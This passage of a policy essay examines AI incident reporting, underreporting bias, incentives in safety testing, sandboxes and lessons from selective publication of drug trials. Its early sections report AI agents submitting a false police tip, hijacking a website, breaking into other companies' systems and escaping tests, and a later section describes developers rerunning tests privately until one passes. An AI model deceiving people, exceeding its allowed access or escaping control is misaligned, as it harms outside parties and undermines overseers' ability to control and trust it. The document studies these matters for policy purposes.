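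In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the Business Times covered the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate it. Even an officer who read it closely would probably have thought it was a person's prank, because the evidence that an AI had sent it was in Anthropic's logs.

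In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in early September, according to Mission Local. The Next Web writes that outside researchers found the hijacking, which both OpenAI and the AI Office had missed. OpenAI has since filed an EU incident report. It filed no formal report on another event, known as the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson says in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published by the news site Euractiv. The AI Office knew about that event and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

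Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and companies report 20 of them within a month and another 60 over the following three months. An official would see 20 incidents for the latest month and 80 for a month half a year earlier, so incidents would appear to have fallen by three quarters even though the actual number hadn't changed.

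### What public databases pick up

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor can't fill these gaps, because they depend on published accounts. Journalists couldn't write about Anthropic's three break-ins before Anthropic found them. Both databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure are possible, but their counts don't reliably indicate how common each kind is.

News coverage favors companies and products that readers have heard of. Almost any newspaper would cover a mistake by ChatGPT, but even the local paper may ignore the same mistake by a little-known hospital scheduling tool. Editors and automated searches are also more likely to miss events reported only in less widely spoken languages. Lawsuits make harms more visible by giving journalists documents and a named victim, so people who can't afford a lawyer are likely to be underrepresented.

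Entries in the AI Incident Database don't all represent the same amount of harm. The database groups news reports about the same event into a single incident. A faulty system that wrongly cuts off benefits for thousands of people could appear as one entry, and so could one offensive chatbot reply. Counting entries gives the two equal weight.

Searching for incidents can create an apparent trend. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to look through old logs, and Meta also disclosed an incident that summer. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a jump in the second half of 2026. Part of the jump may be real, since models have become better at hacking, but part comes from companies searching more thoroughly.

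### The case for narrow definitions

One good reason not to make companies report everything is that an agency has only so many people to read reports, so important ones can get lost. Suppose an agency can examine 500 reports a year. A narrow rule brings in 20 reports, all serious, while a broad rule brings in 20,000, of which 200 are serious. If the agency examines 500 of the 20,000 at random, it will find about 5 serious ones, compared with 20 under the narrow rule.

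An agency could sort the reports first. If a quick screening kept 80% of the serious reports and 1.5% of the others, staff would have 457 left to read, including 160 serious ones. Security companies already filter events on a much larger scale. Palo Alto's representative said that its security center narrows about 90 billion events a day down to a few that need a person's attention. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's system. However, a date and a "short and plain statement" may not give staff enough information to separate a serious event from a trivial one.

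Broad rules can also encourage trivial reports. If a company can be fined for leaving something out but not for including too much, its lawyers will tell it to file when in doubt. Vague definitions make this worse because they leave more cases in doubt.

Companies also have reason to fear legal trouble. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena, who favor broader reporting duties, acknowledge that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Under the European Commission's reporting template, filing a report doesn't amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An injured person might still be able to use the same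 facts in a lawsuit.

A duty to report deception could also discourage tests that try to provoke it, which is a sensible reason for SB 53's exception. That reason doesn't apply when a test accidentally harms an outside company, because the developer didn't intend that result.

California's legislature accepted a version of these arguments. According to the committee's analysis, the bill's authors responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing several incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". After the Hugging Face breach, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

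That reply is reasonable for a stolen laptop or an employee who falls for a fake email, since neither reveals much about AI. It is less convincing when the company's own model does the hacking. OpenAI itself seems to think the law is too weak. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A narrow definition also tends to cover the events that officials are most likely to learn about without a report. If an AI system killed more than 50 people, the government would probably hear about it before any report arrived. It is much less likely to hear about an agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody, unless the developer reports it.

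## How biased reports change a decision to relax or tighten a rule

Suppose a regulator will relax a rule if an AI system causes less than one harm per million uses. Over 10 million uses it receives 4 reports, or 0.4 per million, so it relaxes the rule. If r is the reporting probability, the best estimate of the true rate is

true rate = 0.4 ÷ r harms per million uses

If fewer than 40% of harms reach the regulator (r < 0.4), this is above the limit and the regulator should have kept the rule.

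| Reporting probability | Best estimate of harms per million uses | 95% confidence interval | Decision on the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.0 | Relax |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.5 | Relax |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.6 | Borderline |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 to 5.1 | Keep |
| 10% | 4.0 | 1.1 to 10.2 | Keep |

Four reports are weak evidence even if every harm is reported, because chance alone could produce 4 harms from a system at the limit. If each harm has a 10% chance of being reported, the whole interval is above the limit. In the invented example of harmful medical advice, only 13 in 10,000 harms reached officials. At that rate, 4 reports would imply about 300 harms per million uses.

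Some reports also turn out to be wrong. If two of the four reports were about harms that had nothing to do with AI, the regulator could relax the rule as long as at least 20% of harms were reported to it.

### When there are no reports

A lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety when a smaller share of harms is reported. Suppose we expect a system to cause 5 harms over some period. If every harm leads to a report, the chance of seeing no reports is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so seeing none is very good evidence that the system is safer than expected. If only 10% of harms lead to a report, the expected number of reports is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%.

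Suppose the regulator initially thinks the system is equally likely to be dangerous, with 5 expected harms, or safe, with 0.5. After a period without reports, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 1% under full reporting, but only to 39% under 10% reporting.

Whether a 39% probability of danger is too high to relax the rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let H be the harm from relaxing the rule for a dangerous system, and B the benefit lost by keeping it for a safe one. Relaxing the rule is better only if the probability of danger is below B ÷ (B + H), which is 20% if H is four times B. With that threshold, the regulator should relax the rule under full reporting and keep it under 10% reporting, even though it has received no reports in either case.

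### When a useless product is worth submitting

Harm reports arrive after release, so a company that wants permission in advance usually offers test results instead. The company often knows better than the regulator whether its product works. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) worked out how strict a test must be to discourage a company from submitting a product it knows is bad.

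The regulator first commits to a test. The company then decides whether to pay for it, and can't get its money back if the product fails. Let C be the cost of the test, V the value of approval to the company, and α the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a useless product passes. A company with a useless product expects to make αV − C by submitting it. This is a loss only if

α < C ÷ V

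*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a drug trial costs $10 million and has a false-positive rate of 5%. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to make $40 million. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. If companies run trials on all of them, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would make trials of useless drugs unprofitable again.

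The same 5% standard can therefore be strict for one product and lax for another. Bates and colleagues also calculated how much a company could expect to make by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming the trials cost $50 million.

| Standard of evidence | Chance a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
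| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The table shows why relaxing a standard of evidence can do more damage than you would expect from counting past mistakes. A looser test passes more of the bad products already being submitted, and it also leads developers to submit more products. However, real regulators use judgment as well as formulas, and Bates and colleagues describe the third standard as looser than usual.

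Tetenov's own estimates for drugs give looser limits. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), he divides an average final-stage trial cost (C) of $119 million by an average value (V) of $802 million and gets a limit of 14.9%. For a drug with sales in the top tenth, the limit is 2.7%. He also shows that, in his model, a test stricter than C ÷ V adds no deterrence and rejects more good products. The limit is meant for a regulator who doesn't know how many bad proposals to expect. A regulator with good reason to believe that most applicants are honest could go somewhat above it.

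For AI, the likely problem is that tests cost little compared with what permission is worth. If a safety test costs $100,000 (C) and a waiver is worth $100 million (V), the false-positive rate has to be below 0.1%. A regulator could also raise C by charging a larger fee or lower V by granting a smaller permission.

### When companies can repeat the test in private

The result still holds if a company tries again, provided it pays the full cost each time. Tetenov points out that if one attempt loses money on average, a hundred attempts will too. But a developer that has built an automated test can usually run it again for very little money.

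Suppose approval is worth $50 million, the first run costs $1 million and the false-positive rate is 1%. That rate is below the 2% limit, so a company with a useless product should stay away. But if further runs cost $10,000 each and the results vary independently, 100 runs cost about $2 million in total and give the company a 63% chance of at least one pass. It can expect to make almost $30 million by submitting the best result. To deter it, the regulator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02%, a hundredth of the original limit.

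In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a matching conclusion about researchers who test several hypotheses at once. The regulator needs no correction for multiple testing if costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, but needs a full correction if all costs are fixed. Private testing of AI models is much closer to the fixed-cost case, and a regulator can't make the correction without knowing how many tests were run.

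A company can also keep running one test until the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this by replacing the usual measure of statistical significance with a running score that works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the product is useless. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler can't expect to come out ahead by choosing when to stop, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. A regulator that approves a product when its score reaches 100 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at 1% or less, no matter when the company stops the test.

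This works only if the score includes all the data. A company that secretly abandons a bad run and starts again at $1 gets extra chances to reach $100, and the regulator doesn't count them.

Other assumptions are also doubtful for AI. The regulator must know α, but for most safety tests nobody knows how often a dangerous model would pass. It also needs a reasonable estimate of V, which may be hard to make for a product with no market yet. Tetenov's game is played once, with no reputations at stake. A company that expects to seek more approvals, or that could face lawsuits, has an extra reason not to submit a bad product, so the limit may be too strict for it.

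*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) adds that a company's decision to pay for a trial is itself evidence, because it suggests that the company expects to pass. Cheap private testing weakens this evidence too, because a developer that has already seen the result, or can keep testing until it gets a result it likes, risks very little by applying.

### Sandboxes and waivers

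American developers don't generally need approval to release a model, so the closest match to this theory is a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under relaxed rules for a limited time and gives the government information in return. If the trial goes well, lawmakers may relax the rules for everyone.

| | Utah | Texas | Federal SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since May 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Bill introduced by Senator Ted Cruz in September 2025 |
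| Relief | An agreement can reduce fines or allow time to fix violations, for 12 months with one extension | The state can't enforce the waived rules for up to 36 months | Federal agencies could waive or modify rules for two years, with renewals |
| What participants report | Whatever the agreement requires, plus any consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorized use of data | Performance, steps to reduce risk, and feedback from consumers and others affected, every three months | Incidents that harm people or cause economic damage |
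| Who receives the reports | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Department of Information Resources | White House science office and the relevant agency |
| Route to a permanent change | The office recommends legislation | Yearly report to the legislature, with recommendations | Yearly report to Congress |

Participants write most of this evidence themselves. Officials in Utah and Texas can review it and ask questions, but neither law as enacted requires an outside auditor to confirm it. In Texas, companies collect the consumer feedback they pass on to officials. Under Utah's law, participants must report harms immediately, and a harm may lead to their removal from the program. This is a sensible way to protect consumers, but it can punish companies for reporting the information the program most needs.

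In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let Doctronic, a health startup, use AI to renew some prescriptions. The company had told the state that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but 4. But planning urgent-care treatment is quite different from renewing prescriptions. Utah also planned for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, which is much better evidence because it covers the actual product in use. Even if the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83.

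Sandbox results may also fail to predict what happens when the rule is lifted. Joining is voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide probably don't join. Those that do join know that officials are watching, and they can leave. If a sandbox has ten companies of equal size, and six cause 1 harm per 10,000 uses while four cause 4, the average is 2.2. If the four worst companies drop out before the final report, the average falls to 1.0, and lawmakers who would accept a rate of 2 will lift the rule. They can avoid this mistake by asking for results from every company that entered, including those that left.

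### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

Governments also relax AI rules without claiming that harm is low. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 delayed them until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

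When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued mainly that nobody was ready. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and several member states hadn't yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Outsiders could check both claims. The Commission also drew on consultations in which businesses described their costs and uncertainty, and it published a staff analysis instead of a full impact assessment. A few months earlier, more than 40 European companies had signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause.

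Developers' safety results therefore don't seem to have played much part. Selection bias affected the evidence about costs, because companies that expect a rule to be expensive have more reason to answer a consultation than people who might benefit from it. Job applicants rejected by an algorithm, for example, often don't know that one was used. The Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems hadn't started, so the Commission had no official count of harms to compare with the cost estimates. It could show that the regulatory system wasn't ready, but it couldn't show how much harm the extra 16 months would allow.

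### What moved California

Tightening has recently followed particular incidents. Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. Its preamble refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and to AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) names the Hugging Face attack. Newsom gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent cases.

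Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of these ideas, including an emergency "kill switch", were in the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Other things had changed besides the incidents. That month a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown.

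Under recommendations released on November 18, California would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to disclose critical safety incidents, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

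The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many tests were run, so readers can't calculate how often models escape. That rate doesn't matter much for some of the proposals. One confirmed escape proves that escapes are possible, however many others went unreported, and that may be enough to justify requiring a working off switch. But regulators would need the rate to set a rule that depends on how often models escape, such as a limit on the number of tests with internet access.

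### What happens to the company that speaks up

Disclosure has led to legal trouble for OpenAI. California's attorney general investigated the company and then, in the week of the November recommendations, sued it over the attacks its agents had carried out. In the EU, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after they volunteered documents, and the Commission reportedly plans to investigate both. The lawsuit is about the attacks, not the disclosure, and a company shouldn't escape responsibility by confessing, but other developers will notice what happened after these companies disclosed information.

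A purely self-interested company would compare the cost of disclosing, D, with the cost of being caught later, L, multiplied by the chance q that somebody else finds out. It would disclose only if

D < q × L

If disclosure costs $20 million and being caught costs $100 million, a company would disclose only when the chance of discovery is above 20%. That chance was high for the Hugging Face breach because the victim had already announced the attack. It was probably much lower for the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its old logs, yet Anthropic disclosed those too. Companies may care about more than these costs, or they may expect employees to talk. The legal penalty for silence is small, at most $1 million under SB 53.

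New rules for every large developer discourage candid reporting less than an investigation of one developer does, because they don't put the candid company at a disadvantage. That company may even want such rules, as OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests.

A regulator that judges developers by their own reports can discourage candor and also mistake a drop in reports for a drop in harm. Suppose two developers each cause 12 harms in 10 million uses, which is over the limit of one per million. One reports 11 of them and the other reports 3. The regulator restricts the first and relaxes the rules for the second, and all of the first developer's customers move to the second. There are still 24 harms in 20 million uses, but the number of reports falls from 14 to 6, so the regulator will probably conclude that the restriction worked.

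### When reports go up

A rise in reports could likewise come from more harm, more use or better reporting. If California adopts the wider definition, events like the Hugging Face breach will start to count as critical safety incidents. The first yearly totals under that definition could then be much higher than the old ones, even if models have become safer.

One check is to look separately at harms that almost always come to light. Suppose a system causes 10 severe harms and 1,000 minor ones every year. In the first year, 90% of the severe harms and 10% of the minor ones are reported, for a total of about 109 reports. The company then improves its complaints channel, and the reporting rates rise to 95% and 30%. The total nearly triples to about 310, while reports of severe harm hardly change. If the system had become three times as dangerous, reports of severe harm would have tripled too.

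This check is less useful for harms that are rare or completely new. With one or two severe events a year, a regulator can't tell a real change from chance. The regulator can also sort reports by the date of the event, since a company that has just searched its old logs will report many events from earlier years.

### How much evidence a government should wait for

If the evidence is biased, governments can demand better evidence before they act, or they can act without it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof predictably favors inaction, because companies control much of the information, researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and risks without a precedent leave no record. The tobacco industry spent decades calling for more research while it had good reason to know that smoking was harmful. The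 paper proposes that governments start with rules designed to produce information, such as requirements to register models and document how developers test them. Governments can adopt such rules without first proving that a particular harm is happening.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the California report's lead writers, and 19 other researchers argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should rest on scientific understanding instead of hype. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, monitoring afterward and legal protection for outside researchers. They don't limit evidence to confirmed injuries. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues used history, modeling and simulations as well as experiments.

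Both groups would make companies disclose more, but they differ on what governments should do in the meantime. The best argument for waiting is that a bad rule also does harm. It can delay a useful medical tool or entrench the large companies that can afford to comply. These losses are as hard to see as unreported incidents, because nobody files a report about a product that never came out. If a lack of evidence always counted as a sign of concealment, no developer could show that a rule was unnecessary.

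The best argument against waiting for proof of harm is that the regulated developers influence how long the wait will be. Demanding proof is reasonable where it would turn up if the harm existed, as with taxi crashes, but much less so where the chance of a harm being reported may be 10% or lower. Reporting rules are a good first step there because they are usually less burdensome and easier to reverse than a ban, and they make harms more likely to be reported. They still take staff time, and they can reveal security weaknesses if the agency handles the reports badly.

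Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since become documented concerns. The law was meant to produce this kind of evidence, but much of it reached California through voluntary disclosures, the victims of attacks and the press. An official checking the public record in June 2026 would have found nothing about the German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked in May.

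## What drug trials showed about selective publication

Measuring how much selective publication misleads readers requires comparing the published results with the unpublished ones. Nobody outside the companies can make this comparison for AI, but researchers have made it for antidepressants, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held results that never appeared in a medical journal.

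A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the FDA in advance about every trial it intends to use in its application, and exactly how it will collect and analyze the data. When it applies, it reports the results by those methods and gives the FDA's statisticians the raw data to check. It can't drop a trial because the drug failed, or switch to a measure that showed better results.

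### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with journal articles about the same trials. Companies had tested the 12 drugs, approved between 1987 and 2004, against placebo in 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for an article about each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer whether one had been published.

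The FDA judged a trial positive if the drug clearly beat the placebo on the main measure chosen in advance. Turner and colleagues called a trial questionable if it was neither positive nor clearly negative, for example if the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several others.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article |
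|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen 48 apparently positive trials, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51%. Unpublished trials account for about half of the gap, since 73% of the 51 articles would have been positive if they had all agreed with the FDA. The other half comes from the 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success.

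The journal articles also overstated the drugs' benefit. In the FDA's data for all the trials, patients on the drugs improved by 0.31 standard deviations more than patients on placebo. The difference was 0.37 in the FDA's data for the published trials alone and 0.41 in the journal articles, 32% higher than in the FDA's data for all the trials. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

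When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, every drug still worked better than placebo, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. That exaggeration still matters to a patient deciding whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, said his journal had been trying to publish more negative results since 2002, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. The researchers left out articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the 23 missing trials had probably appeared in those articles.

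Readers couldn't have detected the missing trials from the journals alone. A common check for missing trials is to see whether small trials report larger benefits than big ones, as they would if small trials with poor results had gone unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this check to the published trials and found no such pattern, although for one drug 67% of the trials were missing. This is probably because the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153.

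### The newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA again judged half of the trials positive, and all 15 of those were published in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs by the same method.

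Six of the other eight trials were never published. The last two were published only in a combined article, which reported a significant benefit after departing from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out. Under the planned method, the two trials together showed no significant benefit.

The inflation in the drugs' measured benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. It falls to about zero if one counts only the doses the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials, so this count leaves out many of the results that companies would most want to hide.

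The list of trials in the follow-up suggests that public registration helped get negative trials published. Eight of the negative trials have a public registry number, and all eight appeared in journals, six of them openly as negative. Of the seven without a number, only one appeared. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because five of those seven tested one drug, vilazodone, and the unregistered trials may also be older. Turner and colleagues think new rules played a major part in the improvement, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have been enough to cause it.

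### Switching the main result

The 11 articles that made unsuccessful trials look positive had all switched outcomes. Nine left out the result on the original main measure, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result.

Switching outcome measures inflates results for the same reason as publishing only the best of many benchmark scores. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit on any one measure, it has a 30% chance of showing one on at least one of 14 independent measures. Measures in real trials overlap, which lowers that figure.

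Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how common outcome switching still was once trials had to be registered. They examined all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, which had an average of about 14 planned outcomes each. For each trial, they checked whether the article reported every outcome the researchers had named before the trial began. They accepted any change the article disclosed, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan.

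Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

The figure of 58 may overstate the problem, since one missing minor outcome was enough for a trial to count, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes made treatments look better. More worryingly, 13 trials, about a fifth, left out a planned main outcome altogether.

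Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, but took five months on average. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that these articles broke. Registration made it possible to detect outcome switching, but checking each trial still took between one and seven hours, and editors often didn't correct the record when they were told about the problem.

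### Who pays for the trial

A company can also get a good result from a trial that it publishes in full and reports as planned. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, compared drug and device studies paid for by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results on how well the product worked, according to a summary of the review collected by Altmetric. If half of the other studies were favorable, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would be. The manufacturers' studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results.

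The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). The association is well established, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may mostly fund large trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work, and those trials would have favorable results whoever ran them.

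Another explanation is the choice of comparator, the treatment a new drug is tested against. If 55% of patients improve on the new drug, 55% on its best competitor and 40% on placebo, the company can report a 15-point benefit by choosing placebo. The comparison is biased if the company chose placebo because it was easier to beat. The trial would still pass the usual checks for bias, which look mainly at how well the researchers ran it, such as whether they assigned patients at random. That would fit the finding by Lundh and colleagues that standard checks couldn't explain the industry's better results.

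### Registration, a results law and the missing fines

Congress called for a public registry of trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but many researchers ignored it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials registered in advance. The next year the registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues' follow-up.

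Because registration shows that a trial exists but not what it found, a 2007 law requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's main completion date. Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) notes that this requirement applies whether the results are good or bad, and whether or not the product is ever approved. The law doesn't cover observational studies or phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law doesn't apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site.

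Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that sponsors had posted results within a year for 13% of the trials that the law probably covered, and for 38% by September 2013. Companies complied more often than universities and government agencies, which suggests that some sponsors failed to report through neglect rather than to protect sales.

A rule clarifying the law on reporting trial results took effect in 2017. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre still called compliance "poor, and not improving", and thought weak enforcement was the likely cause. According to InSight+, sponsors had posted results, on time or late, for 64% of the trials in the study.

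In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and very likely required to report results had not done so, which means about 70% had. The three audits covered different sets of trials, so the rise from 38% to 64% to 70% is only a rough guide to the trend. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that only 48% of results in Europe appear within the legal deadline. The European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

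The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, and Columbia Gorge News reports that none had led to a fine. It sent formal notices to two more companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial*). Turner and colleagues put the uncollected fines at more than $5 billion in 2022. Given such weak enforcement, it is perhaps surprising that 70% of trials have results.

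Some of the pressure comes from outside government. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs a public website that tracks overdue trials and ranks their sponsors, because the FDA doesn't publish such a list.

Companies more reliably complete and publish studies when the FDA asks for them specifically. RAPS's *Study* describes July 2026 research on studies the FDA requested when approving a drug. Companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. This may be because the FDA knows exactly which studies to expect, or because the company has a product on the market to protect.

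### Why positive heart trials became rare

If registration stops researchers from picking their best outcome after seeing the results, positive results should become less common. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all the later ones had.

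Kaplan and Irvin's best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the trial researchers had been free to call that the main result, almost half of the trials could have looked positive, not far from the earlier 57%.

It still doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. All the trials after 2000 were registered, so there are no unregistered trials from the same period to compare them with, and anything else that changed around then could also have caused the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which left less room for a new drug to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

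The main outcomes also differed between the earlier and later trials, but this can't explain most of the fall. About half of the earlier trials used an indirect main measure, such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to shift than the death rate. Only 4 of the later 25 did. But by a rough sorting of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

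Positive results can also become rarer long after registration has become routine. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined 35 fertility trials. The share of trials without a significant main result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while trials became much larger. The first period had only five trials, so this is weak evidence, but it shows why a before-and-after comparison needs care.

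In the antidepressant trials, by contrast, companies had given the FDA their main measures in advance for both the older and the newer drugs, and about half of the trials in each group were positive. Choosing the main measure in advance therefore doesn't make success rare when the treatment works. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show cause. It supports the idea that registration removes some false successes, but it isn't a reason to expect an 8% success rate in every field that adopts registration.

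### What carries over to AI

Turner and colleagues could measure the bias because the FDA had the results of the failed trials. No AI regulator has a developer's complete test results, so nobody can calculate the equivalent of the 32% inflation for system cards, and there is no reason to think the number would be the same. The drug trials make it reasonable to guess that the bias is upward where a company wants a high score.

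The FDA gets complete data because a company can't sell a drug without its approval. American AI developers generally need no approval, so a state that wanted all their results would have to rely on fines or publicity. Companies tend to leave results unreported when a government can fine them but doesn't, as happened under the results law.

A drug also contains the same molecule decades after its trial, so late results are still useful. A developer may update or replace an AI model within months, so a result published a year after the test would often describe a product that nobody uses anymore. Any deadline for reporting AI results would have to be tied to the model's release. The test plan may also go out of date for honest reasons, for example if the model gains a new tool halfway through. COMPare's rule suits this well, since it lets researchers change anything as long as they disclose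 the change.

Naming the main outcome in advance is harder for AI models than for drugs. An antidepressant is supposed to relieve depression, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer can choose among hundreds of benchmarks. Pre-registration therefore works much better for narrow claims, such as that a tutor raises math scores, than for broad ones, such as that a model is safe. Google's trial in Sierra Leone shows that an AI company can pre-register a narrow claim.

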